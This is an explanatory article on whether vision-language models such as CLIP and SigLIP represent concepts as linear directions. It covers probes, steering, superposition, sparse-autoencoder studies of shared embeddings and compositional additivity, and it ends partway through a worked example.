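# The Linear Representation Hypothesis in Vision-Language Models: Evidence from Linear Probes and Scaling Laws

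## Linear representation, linear probes and scaling laws

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that neural networks represent concepts as directions in their activation space. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at a given layer and, in sequence models, at a given position in the sequence. It can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. If the hypothesis holds for the concept "dog", activations for pictures with a dog lie further along a particular direction than activations for pictures without one. A weighted sum of the activation's entries can then detect the dog, and moving the activation along that direction may make the network behave as though a dog were present.

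Most of the evidence comes from language models that process only text. A vision-language model (VLM) processes both images and text, so it can receive the concept "dog" as pixels or as a word. It may not represent the two with the same direction, or with a direction at all. It is also unclear what happens to such directions as models grow. Larger models usually make fewer errors, often along a regular curve, and some of these curves are "linear" in a sense unrelated to linear representation.

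### Two kinds of vision-language model

A contrastive model, such as OpenAI's CLIP or Google's SigLIP, consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. The image encoder typically cuts a picture into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of transformer layers, which combine information across patches. It then condenses them into a single vector, the image embedding. The text encoder likewise turns a caption into a single vector. Training raises the similarity between the embeddings of a picture and its own caption, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Because both embeddings have the same number of dimensions, they share one space, and a user can classify a picture by checking whether its embedding is closer to that of "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat".

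A generative VLM, such as LLaVA or Qwen-VL, writes text about an image. Its image encoder, often taken from a contrastive model, feeds a language model through a projector, a small network that converts the patch vectors to the width the language model expects. The converted vectors enter the language model in the same sequence as the words of the user's question. An image 336 pixels square, split into patches 14 pixels square, takes up 24 × 24 = 576 positions in that sequence. At every position, each layer reads a running vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it.

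A researcher can read activations inside the image encoder, after the projector, at any layer of the language model, or, in a contrastive model, in the shared embedding space. A language-model layer has hundreds of vectors per picture, so the researcher must pick a position or average over several, while the shared embedding has only one. Reading a property at one of these places is weak evidence that it can be read at another, because a property that is easy to read in the image encoder may fade before the language model writes its answer, and later layers may work out a property that the encoder never made explicit.

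### Versions of the hypothesis

The current use of the term goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They describe a representation as linear if every feature (their word for a property of the input, close to "concept") has its own direction W, and the activation is the sum of the active directions, each weighted by how strongly its feature is present. For a picture of a red car that gives

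h = x_red · W_red + x_car · W_car + …

The features may be very complicated functions of the pixels, since only the last step, from features to activation, has to be linear. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to favour this format because most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, so when a feature lies along a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in a single step.

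Their definition leaves open how many features it covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024), an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished a weak hypothesis, that some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong one, that all or the vast majority are. Smith considered the weak form well supported but the strong form speculative, because the many successes all came from people looking for directions and do not show what proportion of the network works that way. Smith also argued that a network need not explicitly represent everything it can do. For example, a chess program may move its knights correctly using a collection of circuits and heuristics, without any vector that represents the rule. In a later review of the essay, Smith judged its title too cautious and preferred to say flatly that the strong hypothesis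 is wrong.

A different ambiguity occupied Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. They worked with counterfactual pairs, which differ in one concept only, such as "king" and "queen", and distinguished three things that "linear" might mean:

- Subspace: the differences queen − king, woman − man and so on all lie along a common direction.
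- Measurement: a linear probe, meaning a linear classifier or regression that someone trains on frozen activations, can predict the concept.
- Intervention: adding a suitable vector to the activation changes the concept in the output.

For the last layer of a language model they could tie the three together. That layer scores each possible next word y by the inner product of the activation h with an output vector u(y), and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. In a ratio of two probabilities the total cancels, which leaves

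log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u(queen) − u(king)).

The difference between the two output vectors is thus an exact linear readout of the odds. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) examined why many pairs share one direction. For a simplified model of language with yes-or-no concepts, they proved that if the model's log-odds for a concept match the concept's overall frequency in every context, the differences for that concept become parallel, except in a subspace the theorem does not control. They also showed that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, still tends to align the differences when this strong condition fails.

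These proofs cover next-word prediction at the final layer. An image encoder and a projector come many layers earlier, and a contrastive model does not predict next words, so whether most of a VLM represents concepts linearly is an empirical question.

### Probes, mean differences and steering

A logistic probe is the standard tool for a yes-or-no concept. Given an activation h, it computes

p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

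The inner product w · h multiplies matching entries and sums the results, b is a constant, and σ maps the total to a value between 0 and 1, so that p serves as the probability that the concept is present. The probe classifies the concept as present when w · h + b exceeds zero. The boundary between the two classes is a straight line in two dimensions and a hyperplane, the flat equivalent of a line, in more. Training adjusts w and b on labelled examples and does not change the network.

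A concept direction can also come from simple averaging. If μ₁ is the mean activation over inputs with the concept and μ₀ the mean over inputs without it, the difference of means is

v = μ₁ − μ₀.

Steering adds a concept direction to an activation,

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength, and then lets the rest of the network run on h′. If the output changes as the concept would predict, the direction has an effect on behaviour as well as a correlation with the input.

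In a toy network with two-dimensional activations, two pictures with the concept give (3,1) and (4,0), and two without it give (1,1) and (0,2). The means are (3.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so their difference is v = (3,−1). The table gives each activation's score v · h and the output of a logistic probe with weights (1,0) and b = −2.

| Activation | Concept present? | Score v · h | Probe output p |
|---|---|---|---|
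| (3,1) | yes | 8 | 0.73 |
| (4,0) | yes | 12 | 0.88 |
| (1,1) | no | 2 | 0.27 |
| (0,2) | no | −2 | 0.12 |

A threshold of 5, the score of the point halfway between the means, separates the two groups. Adding v at full strength to (1,1) gives (4,0), where one of the concept pictures lies, and raises the score from 2 to 12. The rise of 10 is the squared length of v, so a strength of α = 0.3 would raise the score by 3 and bring the activation to the threshold.

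The probe also makes no mistakes, but its weights point in a different direction from v, which is possible because many flat boundaries can separate the same points. Steering three units along the probe's weights would move (1,1) to (4,1), where no picture in the example lies.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that a mean difference and a probe's weights are different kinds of object, even when both are stored as lists of d numbers. Suppose both are (3,−1), and someone doubles the first coordinate of every activation and compensates in the next layer so that the network's behaviour stays the same. The mean difference becomes (6,−1), but the probe's weights must change to (1.5,−1) to keep giving the same scores. Steering with a direction found by probing is still a legitimate experiment, but it assumes a particular way of measuring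 lengths and angles, which papers seldom state.

### What a testable claim has to name

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. They read most of this literature as relying on the weak form, which they doubt should be called a hypothesis, because no finding can refute it. If a concept turns out to have a non-linear representation, a defender can always reply that the weak form only claims that some concepts are represented linearly.

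Their remedy is to make every claim about one named feature in one model, at one location, on one dataset. Each of the four can change the verdict:

- For the feature, they cite work on a model that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black or white stone" reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Probes for "my stone or your stone" reached 99 per cent.
- For the location, they cite a study of a 28-layer language model in which probing and steering worked best at the fifteenth layer.
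- The dataset mattered for GloVe, an early set of word vectors, which solved 75 per cent of one collection of analogies and under 30 per cent of a larger one.
- As for the model, a result for one says nothing certain about its successor, which has other training data and perhaps another architecture.

By this standard, the claim "VLMs represent objects linearly" must be made more specific before anyone can test it. A testable version would be "In this version of CLIP, a linear probe on the image embedding detects dogs in the ImageNet validation images with at least 95 per cent accuracy."

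Lee and colleagues also distinguish between forming a representation and using it. They call a feature linearly represented if some linear readout Wh + b predicts it over the dataset with an average loss of at most ε, a tolerance the researcher sets in advance. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on it produces the matching change in the output. Probes test only whether the representation has formed, so even a very accurate probe cannot by itself show that the model relies on it. Steering experiments can test that. Because linear readability is a matter of degree and the definition gives a yes or no answer, two researchers with the same measurements can reach opposite verdicts if they choose different values of ε. Reporting the probe's accuracy along with the verdict mostly avoids this problem.

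### Superposition

A d-dimensional space has at most d mutually orthogonal directions, but a VLM presumably distinguishes far more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Superposition means storing more concepts than there are dimensions by using directions that partly overlap.

Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in a toy network that compressed five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. The network cleaned up its output with a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

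Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one of them picks up 0.31 of the strength of each neighbour and −0.81 of each of the other two features. The ReLU can remove the negative readings, but the positive ones remain as interference, which does less harm when the features are active less often. The tradeoff between the number of features and interference is much better in high dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the dimension.

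A linear probe may or may not be able to read the features in such a crowded space. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation, where the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, from linear accessibility, where a linear probe recovers each feature's value to within an error ε. If feature j has direction a_j and strength z_j, and b_i is the probe for feature i, the probe's reading is the sum over all j of z_j (b_i · a_j). The term with j = i is the signal, and the other terms are interference. If at most k features are active at once, with strengths no greater than 1, and every product b_i · a_j with j ≠ i is smaller than ε/k, the total interference is at most ε.

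From this, Garg and colleagues derive how many dimensions it takes to store m features when k are active at once. With an unrestricted decoder, classical results give a number that grows like k log(m/k). With linear probes, about k² log m dimensions suffice, and they prove that one cannot do much better. Since m appears only inside the logarithm, linear probes can still read exponentially many features in the number of dimensions. But doubling k from 10 to 20 roughly quadruples the dimensions required. A photograph of a busy street may well contain more concepts than a short sentence, in which case images would be the harder test. When too many other concepts are present, a probe can also fail on a concept that has its own direction.

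### Days of the week

The standard counterexample to the strong form comes from language models. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multi-dimensional features using sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to approximate each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary directions that pointed in similar ways and examined the activations each group reconstructed. Some of these activations formed circles, with the days of the week or the months of the year in calendar order. A single direction can't represent such a circle, because placing the days in order from Monday to Sunday on a line would put Sunday and Monday at opposite ends, even though they are consecutive days.

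Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as working out which day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues regard the circle as linear because it lies in a flat, low-dimensional subspace, and as non-linear only because that subspace has more than one dimension. The circles contradict the version of the hypothesis in which every feature is a single direction, but they are compatible with a weaker version in which activations are sums of parts from small subspaces.

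*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested whether positions between the days on the circle mean anything, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Steering an early layer around the circle at constant speed hardly changed the model's behaviour near each day but changed it quickly in between. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as remarks about the weather did, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while a push of the same size in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours. Time of day therefore has something close to an ordinary concept direction of its own, nearly at right angles to the plane of the days.

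The seven separate states could partly support the strong form, with one direction for each day. A linear probe could pick out any one day, since a straight cut can separate any single point on a circle from the other six. But the seven directions would share a plane and follow calendar order, and a plain list of directions omits that structure. Hue and object orientation are also cyclic, but they vary continuously, so the staircase may not carry over to them. Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work.

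### Straight lines on logarithmic plots

"Linear scaling law" has no settled meaning. It usually refers to a trend that looks straight on a plot with logarithmic axes, and the most common such trend is a power law:

E = A · N^(−α).

If a probe's error E follows a power law in the number of model parameters N, then E = A N^(−α), where A and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms gives log E = log A − α log N, a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes. Every tenfold increase in N multiplies the error by 10^(−α). With α = 0.1, that factor is about 0.79, so a model ten times larger has about a fifth less error, and halving the error takes a model about a thousand times larger.

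Some plots put accuracy on an ordinary axis and only model size on a logarithmic one. A straight line on such a plot means that each tenfold increase in model size adds the same number of percentage points, which is different from a power law. This relation can hold only over a limited range, because accuracy stops at 100 per cent. A power law's straight line also eventually bends if some errors never go away, for instance because test pictures are mislabelled, and a handful of models of similar size will not reveal the bend.

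A power law describes a trend across a series of models, while the linear representation hypothesis describes the geometry of activations inside one model, so the first does not entail the second. For example, a probe for a concept present in half the pictures might have an error of 50 per cent in a small model and 45 per cent in one a hundred times larger, with the sizes in between following an exact power law (α is then about 0.023). The log-log plot would be straight, but a linear probe would do little better than chance in any of the models. Conversely, a concept that a probe reads with 99 per cent accuracy at every size is linearly readable throughout but shows no trend. Even a steep fall in probe error is ambiguous, because a larger model may hold more information about the concept in a form that any classifier could use. Attributing the improvement to linear structure would require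 running a non-linear classifier on the same activations at each size and checking whether the gap between the two classifiers closes.

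## Concept directions in the shared image-text embeddings of CLIP and SigLIP

The shared embedding space of a contrastive model is convenient for finding concept directions because each image and each caption has a single vector there. A probe can find directions only for concepts that someone has already labelled. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a set of directions that together reconstruct the embeddings, and researchers then examine which inputs activate each direction. In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP's successor SigLIP2, and AIMv2, another model that encodes both images and text. They used 600,000 embeddings from COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

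### From an embedding to a few active directions

Stack n embeddings with d entries each as the rows of a matrix A. The SAE has a dictionary D, a matrix whose c rows are the candidate concept directions, with c much larger than d. For each embedding it computes a code, a list of c coefficients that are nearly all zero. If Z holds the codes, then ZD is the reconstruction, and the objective is to

minimise ‖A − ZD‖², with at most k non-zero coefficients in each row of Z.

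An encoder produces the codes. It multiplies each embedding by a weight matrix W and adds constants b, which gives one score per direction, and then an operator Π keeps the k highest scores and sets the rest to zero:

Z = Π(AW + b).

A picture of a red bus might have coefficients for "red", "bus", "street" and a few other directions. Its reconstruction is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its coefficient. Training adjusts W, b and D together to reduce the reconstruction error. Papadimitriou and colleagues mainly used a variant called BatchTopK, which applies the limit on active directions to a whole batch rather than to each embedding. With 100 embeddings and k = 20, it keeps the 2,000 highest scores in the batch, so a crowded picture can have more active directions than a plain one.

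The limit k matters a great deal. Any d independent directions can rebuild every d-dimensional vector exactly, whether or not they mean anything, so a good fit is informative only if few directions are active at a time. The usual measure of fit is

R² = 1 − ‖A − ZD‖² / ‖A − Ā‖²,

where every row of Ā is the average embedding. An R² of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and an R² of 0 is no better than guessing the average each time. Raising k increases R² but spreads each embedding over more directions, which makes the code harder to interpret.

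Papadimitriou and colleagues compared five ways of learning a dictionary, three of them SAEs. On all four models the SAEs gave the best balance between R² and the number of active directions, with BatchTopK slightly ahead. They plotted this comparison as curves. For exact numbers within the SAE family, there is a later study by Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026), *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings*, which gives these R² values for CLIP:

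| SAE type | About 20 active of 4,096 | About 50 active of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| TopK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| BatchTopK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.86 | 0.93 |

The dictionary grows eightfold between the two columns, so the extra active directions do not account for the whole gain.

The encoder in the last row comes from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025). It finds the direction that best matches the embedding, subtracts that direction's contribution, and repeats the process on what is left. The reconstruction is still a weighted sum of directions, but each step depends on the earlier choices, so no single dot product with the embedding gives the coefficient of a later direction. Costa and colleagues take the improvement as evidence that some useful features are not linearly accessible. If they are right,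 the best-fitting linear description of CLIP's embeddings includes features that a linear probe could not fully recover.

Reconstructions with an R² of this size can also leave out information that the model needs. When Dhimoïla and colleagues replaced CLIP's embeddings with reconstructions from an SAE with an R² of 0.84, its accuracy at classifying ImageNet pictures by comparing them with captions fell from 60 to 35 per cent. Part of the drop may come from the change of dataset, since they had trained the SAE on LAION, a collection of web images and captions.

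### Which directions come back after retraining

If the directions belong to the model, a second SAE trained from different random weights should find them again. To check this, Papadimitriou and colleagues matched each direction in one SAE's dictionary with a direction in another's, choosing the pairing that maximized total cosine similarity. They called the average similarity of the pairs the stability. Across five seeds, the stability over all 4,096 directions was only 0.16.

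Stability was far higher for the directions with the most energy, where a direction's energy is its average coefficient over the dataset. The top 512 directions accounted for 99 per cent of the total energy and had a stability of 0.92. They represented common things such as "red" or "two women". Many low-energy directions were also coherent, including ones for yaks and Valentine's Day hearts, but a direction that is hardly ever active has little effect on the total error, so training puts little pressure on the dictionary to recover it. Most specific objects are rare in a general photo collection, so the unstable part of the dictionary probably contains many of the concepts a person would want to look up.

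Papadimitriou and colleagues also varied the training mix, from five image embeddings per text embedding to five text embeddings per image embedding. A mix with more text produced more text directions, while the high-energy directions stayed in similar places. That evidence comes from two-dimensional maps of the dictionary, which distort distances, so it is weaker than the result for seeds.

### Directions for one modality, and the links between them

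A direction's modality score is its average coefficient on images divided by the sum of its average coefficients on images and on text. The score is 1 if only images activate the direction, 0 if only text does, and 0.5 if both activate it equally. In all four models, the scores clustered at 0 and 1. Papadimitriou and colleagues report that a majority of directions respond mainly to one modality, though they give no count, and that these directions account for almost all of the energy.

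It is odd for a direction to respond to only one modality in models trained to pull images towards their captions. Part of the explanation is the modality gap. Image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, and two unrelated images are typically closer together than an image and its caption. A direction might therefore respond to text simply because it points towards the text region. Papadimitriou and colleagues tested this by using each direction to classify embeddings as image or text. Many high-energy directions separated the two almost perfectly, especially in CLIP and AIMv2, but a substantial number did little better than chance, even though only one modality activated them.

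They attribute the mismatch to the encoder's cutoff, which keeps only the k highest scores. Suppose captions score between −0.3 and 0.4 along some direction, pictures score between −0.3 and 0.3, and most of both score near zero. This direction classifies modality poorly. But if a score must exceed 0.35 to be among the highest k, only captions can activate the direction. A linear probe has no such cutoff and might detect the concept in pictures along the same direction, so the modality score depends on the SAE as well as the model.

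To find links between image directions and text directions, Papadimitriou and colleagues introduced the Bridge Score. For a matched picture and caption, let z_i be the coefficient of direction i in the picture's code and w_j the coefficient of direction j in the caption's code. Then

B_ij = E[z_i w_j] · (D_i · D_j),

where E is the average over matched pairs and D_i · D_j is the cosine similarity of the two directions, if both have length one. With an average product of 0.02 and a cosine similarity of 0.5 the score is 0.01. Directions at right angles score zero however often they are active together.

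The two factors are the ones that appear in the similarity between the reconstructed picture and the reconstructed caption:

(Σ z_i D_i) · (Σ w_j D_j) = Σ z_i w_j (D_i · D_j).

The Bridge Scores of all pairs of directions therefore add up to the average similarity between the reconstructions of matched images and captions. In the published examples, an image direction for surfboards has high scores with a cluster of text directions for related captions. On this account, CLIP connects the modalities through many pairs of partly aligned directions, with one direction in each pair for images and one for text. The score uses only matched images and captions, but good matching also requires low similarity between mismatched ones. An image direction active on nearly every image and a text direction active on nearly every caption could therefore have a high score without helping CLIP tell the right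 caption from a wrong one.

### An SAE that favours shared directions

Dhimoïla and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the earlier paper, reached a different picture by changing how the SAE learns. They start from the fact that many dictionaries can fit the same embeddings, so something other than fit has to choose among them. Their Iso-Energy Assumption is that a concept which images and text really share has the same energy in both, with energy now meaning the average squared coefficient:

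E[z_k²] over images = E[z_k²] over text.

In practice they took the matching-pursuit SAE and added a small reward for similarity between the code of a picture and the code of its caption:

loss = reconstruction error − β · (average cosine similarity of matched codes).

The reward is stricter than the assumption. If the codes agree for every pair, the two modalities have equal energy, but the modalities can also have equal energy on average when the codes of individual pairs differ. The reward strength β had almost no effect below about 0.0001, and above 0.001 it produced useless directions that were active on every input.

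The first test used artificial embeddings with known directions. When each shared concept had different directions for images and for text, the ordinary and the aligned SAE recovered the ground truth about equally well, so the reward did not create false shared directions. When each shared concept had a single direction, the ordinary SAE wrongly split it by modality. The average agreement between its activation patterns and the true ones was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the aligned SAE, where 1 would be perfect. Both SAEs had an R² of at least 0.99, so reconstruction quality did not reveal that the ordinary SAE's dictionary was much further from the ground truth.

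On real embeddings from six contrastive models, most of the aligned SAE's directions responded to both modalities and had moderate energy. A handful of single-modality directions had very high energy. These were nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, and were never active on the same input, so they were in effect slight variations on a constant that marks an input as text or as an image. These constants may partly explain why the earlier dictionaries looked so strongly single-modality when weighted by energy.

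Dhimoïla and colleagues then deleted the single-modality directions and measured how often the caption closest to a picture, or the picture closest to a caption, was the right one among 256. The table shows the results in per cent. "L" marks the larger versions, and OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP.

| Model | LAION, all directions | LAION, shared only | COCO, all directions | COCO, shared only |
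|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 88.2 | 76.0 | 53.4 | 43.0 |
| CLIP-L | 90.9 | 89.1 | 56.6 | 53.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 95.2 | 93.3 | 61.7 | 57.5 |
| OpenCLIP-L | 96.4 | 96.4 | 67.8 | 63.3 |
| SigLIP | 90.7 | 90.1 | 63.6 | 58.1 |
| SigLIP2 | 30.7 | 31.3 | 63.6 | 60.0 |

They conclude that the shared directions carry the entire alignment between images and text. That is nearly right for five of the models on LAION, the dataset used to train the SAEs. It is too strong for the small CLIP, which lost 12 points there, and for COCO, where every model lost between 3 and 10 points.

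The deletion also nearly closed the modality gap. In CLIP, the distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding fell from 0.72 to 0.04. Subtracting each modality's average also closes this gap, and it slightly raised CLIP's share of correct matches on LAION, from 88.2 to 89.8 per cent, whereas the deletion lowered it to 76.0. But images and text differ by more than a constant offset, because a classifier based on distances to neighbouring images could still tell the two modalities apart 99 per cent of the time after the subtraction, compared with 63 per cent after the deletion.

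### How far the two accounts disagree

Both studies find that the directions with the most energy mark modality, but they disagree about what connects a picture to its caption. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute the connection to pairs of single-modality directions. Dhimoïla and colleagues explicitly reject this explanation and attribute the connection to directions that the two modalities share.

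Their own measurements suggest that much of the dispute comes from differences between SAEs. They divided the total Bridge Score of pairs that include at least one shared direction by the total for pairs that include none. For CLIP, the ratio was 0.33 with the ordinary matching-pursuit SAE and 4.23 with the aligned one. In four of the other five models, it was above 1 even without any reward for alignment. BatchTopK, the type used in the earlier study, gave 0.97 for CLIP with 4,096 directions. With the larger dictionary and more active directions, it gave 2.71, about the same as the aligned SAE in that setting (2.69). The same embeddings can therefore support either account, depending on the SAE's settings. The ratio also favours shared directions, because it counts a pair of one shared and one single-modality direction in the shared total.

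Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, also attribute part of the split to how the SAE is trained. They prove that if matched embeddings have positive similarity and a fully split dictionary reconstructs all n training pairs, then another dictionary reconstructs them with overlapping codes for every pair, using at most one more active direction per embedding. The new dictionary has n additional directions. The theorem therefore shows that the split is avoidable, but it doesn't establish that CLIP has a single direction for dogs in both pictures and words.

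Their practical remedy was to add a penalty on each matched pair of codes:

Σ √(z_i² + w_i²).

If a picture and its caption each have one coefficient of 1, the penalty is √2, or about 1.41, when they use the same direction and 2 when they use different ones. During training, they also hid the same random subset of directions from both codes. Comparing only the codes to classify pictures, they reached 37 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with their SAE, against 30 with an ordinary TopK SAE. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, they reached 84 per cent against 66. The original embeddings score 69 per cent on ImageNet and 92 on CIFAR-10. Shared directions evidently preserve more of the alignment between pictures and text, though the codes still lose much of CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet.

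### Whether the directions are the model's own units

In the six models that Dhimoïla and colleagues examined, sums of about 20 directions from a few thousand account for roughly 75 to 88 per cent of the variance in the embeddings, and many of the directions have recognisable meanings. The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis predicts both findings. These reconstruction results support the additive structure as a description of the embeddings tested, but they do not establish whether it extends to new combinations of concepts.

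It is harder to argue that the model itself represents concepts along these directions. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on language models also learn different features when the random seed changes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30 per cent of the features in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B were shared across seeds. They recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful decomposition of the activations, not as a list of the features the model uses. In CLIP, dictionaries from different seeds became less alike when Dhimoïla and colleagues added the reward for alignment, with the average distance between them rising from 0.15 to 0.22. They caution that even a perfectly stable dictionary could be wrong, because a consistent bias in the method would also produce the same result every time.

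An SAE may still have found real structure when its directions change between training runs. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. On average, a direction had a close match in about three-quarters of the other runs. Most directions reappeared either nearly every time or almost never, and the ones that reappeared accounted for most of the reconstruction. Together, the others spanned a lower-dimensional subspace that was much the same from run to run. Two runs can fit the same plane equally well with different pairs of axes, in which case the plane is a finding about the model but the choice of axes comes from the SAE. If CLIP's rare directions behave the same way, the evidence for them favours small subspaces over single directions, much as the circular representation of weekdays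 does in language models.

Intervening on the shared embedding is also unlikely to settle the question. A contrastive model only compares whole embeddings, and no later layer uses a dictionary direction separately. Deleting directions can show which ones the comparison depends on, but two dictionaries that span the same subspace will pass that test equally well. In a generative VLM, later layers process the image before the model answers, so steering can test a single direction.

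## Additive concept structure and unseen combinations

A sparse autoencoder shows that a few directions can add up to an embedding the model has already computed. Predicting an embedding in advance also requires each concept to contribute the same vector whatever else the caption contains. If "melted" and "apple" do this, their vectors should add up to the embedding of "melted apple", even if that combination never appeared in the training data. In *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023) looked for such vectors in CLIP's text embeddings.

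### Ideal words

They took captions that combine several factors, such as a colour and an object, and approximated each embedding as a sum with one vector per factor:

u(red car) ≈ u₀ + u_red + u_car.

Here u₀ is the average embedding over all the combinations. Trager and colleagues call the other vectors ideal words, because they combine as words do in a phrase but are not the embeddings of any actual words. If the sums are exact, the embeddings have a linear factorization. Swapping red for blue then shifts the embedding by the same amount for a car as for a house, so the embeddings of "red car", "blue car", "red house" and "blue house" form a parallelogram.

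The vector u_red is the average embedding of all captions that contain "red", minus u₀. When the embeddings are not exactly additive, these averages still give the closest additive approximation in the least-squares sense. Averaging also reduces the effect of context on a word's meaning. In "green house", the word "house" changes how CLIP's encoder represents "green", but the ideal word for green averages over several objects, most of which can only be green in colour. So when Trager and colleagues fed the sum for "green house" to an image generator, "green" meant the colour.

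Using ideal words reduces the number of vectors needed from the product of the concept counts to their sum. For example, five colours, four objects and three places make 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 captions but only 5 + 4 + 3 = 12 ideal words. The inner product of a picture with a sum of vectors is the sum of its inner products with each, so 12 inner products are enough to rank all 60 captions. For MIT-States, a set of pictures labelled with 115 attributes and 245 objects, the number of vectors falls from 28,175 to 360. The table gives CLIP's accuracy in per cent on MIT-States and on UT Zappos, a set of shoe photographs, without further training.

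| Vectors for the labels | MIT-States: both right | Attribute | Object | UT Zappos: both right | Attribute | Object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 7.7 | 16.2 | 47.8 | 12.4 | 17.1 | 55.7 |
| Separate real words | 10.0 | 19.3 | 49.3 | 8.4 | 10.3 | 51.0 |
| Ideal words | 11.5 | 21.4 | 50.8 | 10.8 | 19.2 | 55.3 |

The additive approximation reduces accuracy slightly or not at all, and improves it on MIT-States. But CLIP classifies so few pairs correctly in any version that the comparison is a weak test of the geometry. A second application used CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, on which CLIP classifies hair colour less accurately for some combinations of hair colour and gender than for others. Averaging the caption embeddings over gender cut the gap between average and worst-group accuracy from 14.9 to 1.6 percentage points.

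CLIP's training gives a probabilistic reason to expect some additivity. A softmax converts the inner products of caption and image embeddings into probabilities, and its exponentials turn sums into products. Trager and colleagues prove that, if the image embeddings span the whole space, the caption embeddings are sums of one vector per factor exactly when the factors, such as object and colour, are independent given any image. This independence is plausible for a picture of one red car, where knowing which object a caption names does not help predict the colour it mentions. It fails for a red car next to a blue house, where a caption about the car is more likely to mention red.

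### What perfect generalization would require

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, start from the other end. They suppose that a classifier trained on some combinations works on all the rest, and derive what the embeddings must then look like. Their set-up has a fixed image encoder and k concepts with n values each, so there are n^k combinations, each with one embedding. For every concept, a linear classifier learns from a permitted subset of the combinations. They impose three requirements:

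- Divisibility: for every combination, the embedding space contains some point to which the classifiers would assign exactly those values.
- Transferability: classifiers trained on any permitted subset label all n^k combinations correctly.
- Stability: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability already implies divisibility, but divisibility alone is enough to limit how small the embedding can be.

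The theorem covers concepts with two values and logistic classifiers that gradient descent trains on the usual cross-entropy loss. The permitted subsets are either all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half, or all "crosses", which consist of an anchor combination and the k combinations that change one of its concepts. With ten concepts, that means 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations. Under these conditions, every embedding must be a sum of one vector per concept value, and the difference vectors of any two concepts must be at right angles. The proof is easiest to follow with crosses:

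1. On separable data, gradient descent converges towards the boundary with the widest margin. Its weight vector w points along the shortest segment between the two classes. The proof scales w so that the nearest points on either side score +1 and −1.
2. In a cross, only one combination has the changed value of concept i. It is alone in its class, so it must lie on the margin. Every combination takes this role in some cross, and stability makes the classifier the same in all of them. So every combination scores exactly +1 or −1 for concept i, whatever its other concepts are.
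3. Now take two combinations that differ only in concept i, and call them twins. In the cross around one twin, the shortest segment runs from the other twin to a weighted average of the remaining points. Comparing the crosses around both twins shows that the weights on points that differ in some other concept must add up to zero. Weights cannot be negative, so each is zero and the segment joins the twins themselves. Their difference is 2w/‖w‖², the same for every pair of twins, which makes the embeddings additive.
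4. Changing another concept j leaves the score for i unchanged, by step 2. The difference vector for j is therefore at right angles to the weight vector for i, which is parallel to the difference vector for i.

A two-dimensional example shows why additivity alone is not enough. Suppose the concepts are colour and vehicle, each with two values, and that any three of the four combinations form a permitted subset.

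| Combination | Rectangle | Slanted |
|---|---|---|
| Blue car | (0,0) | (0,0) |
| Red car | (2,0) | (2,0) |
| Blue bus | (0,1) | (2,1) |
| Red bus | (2,1) | (4,1) |
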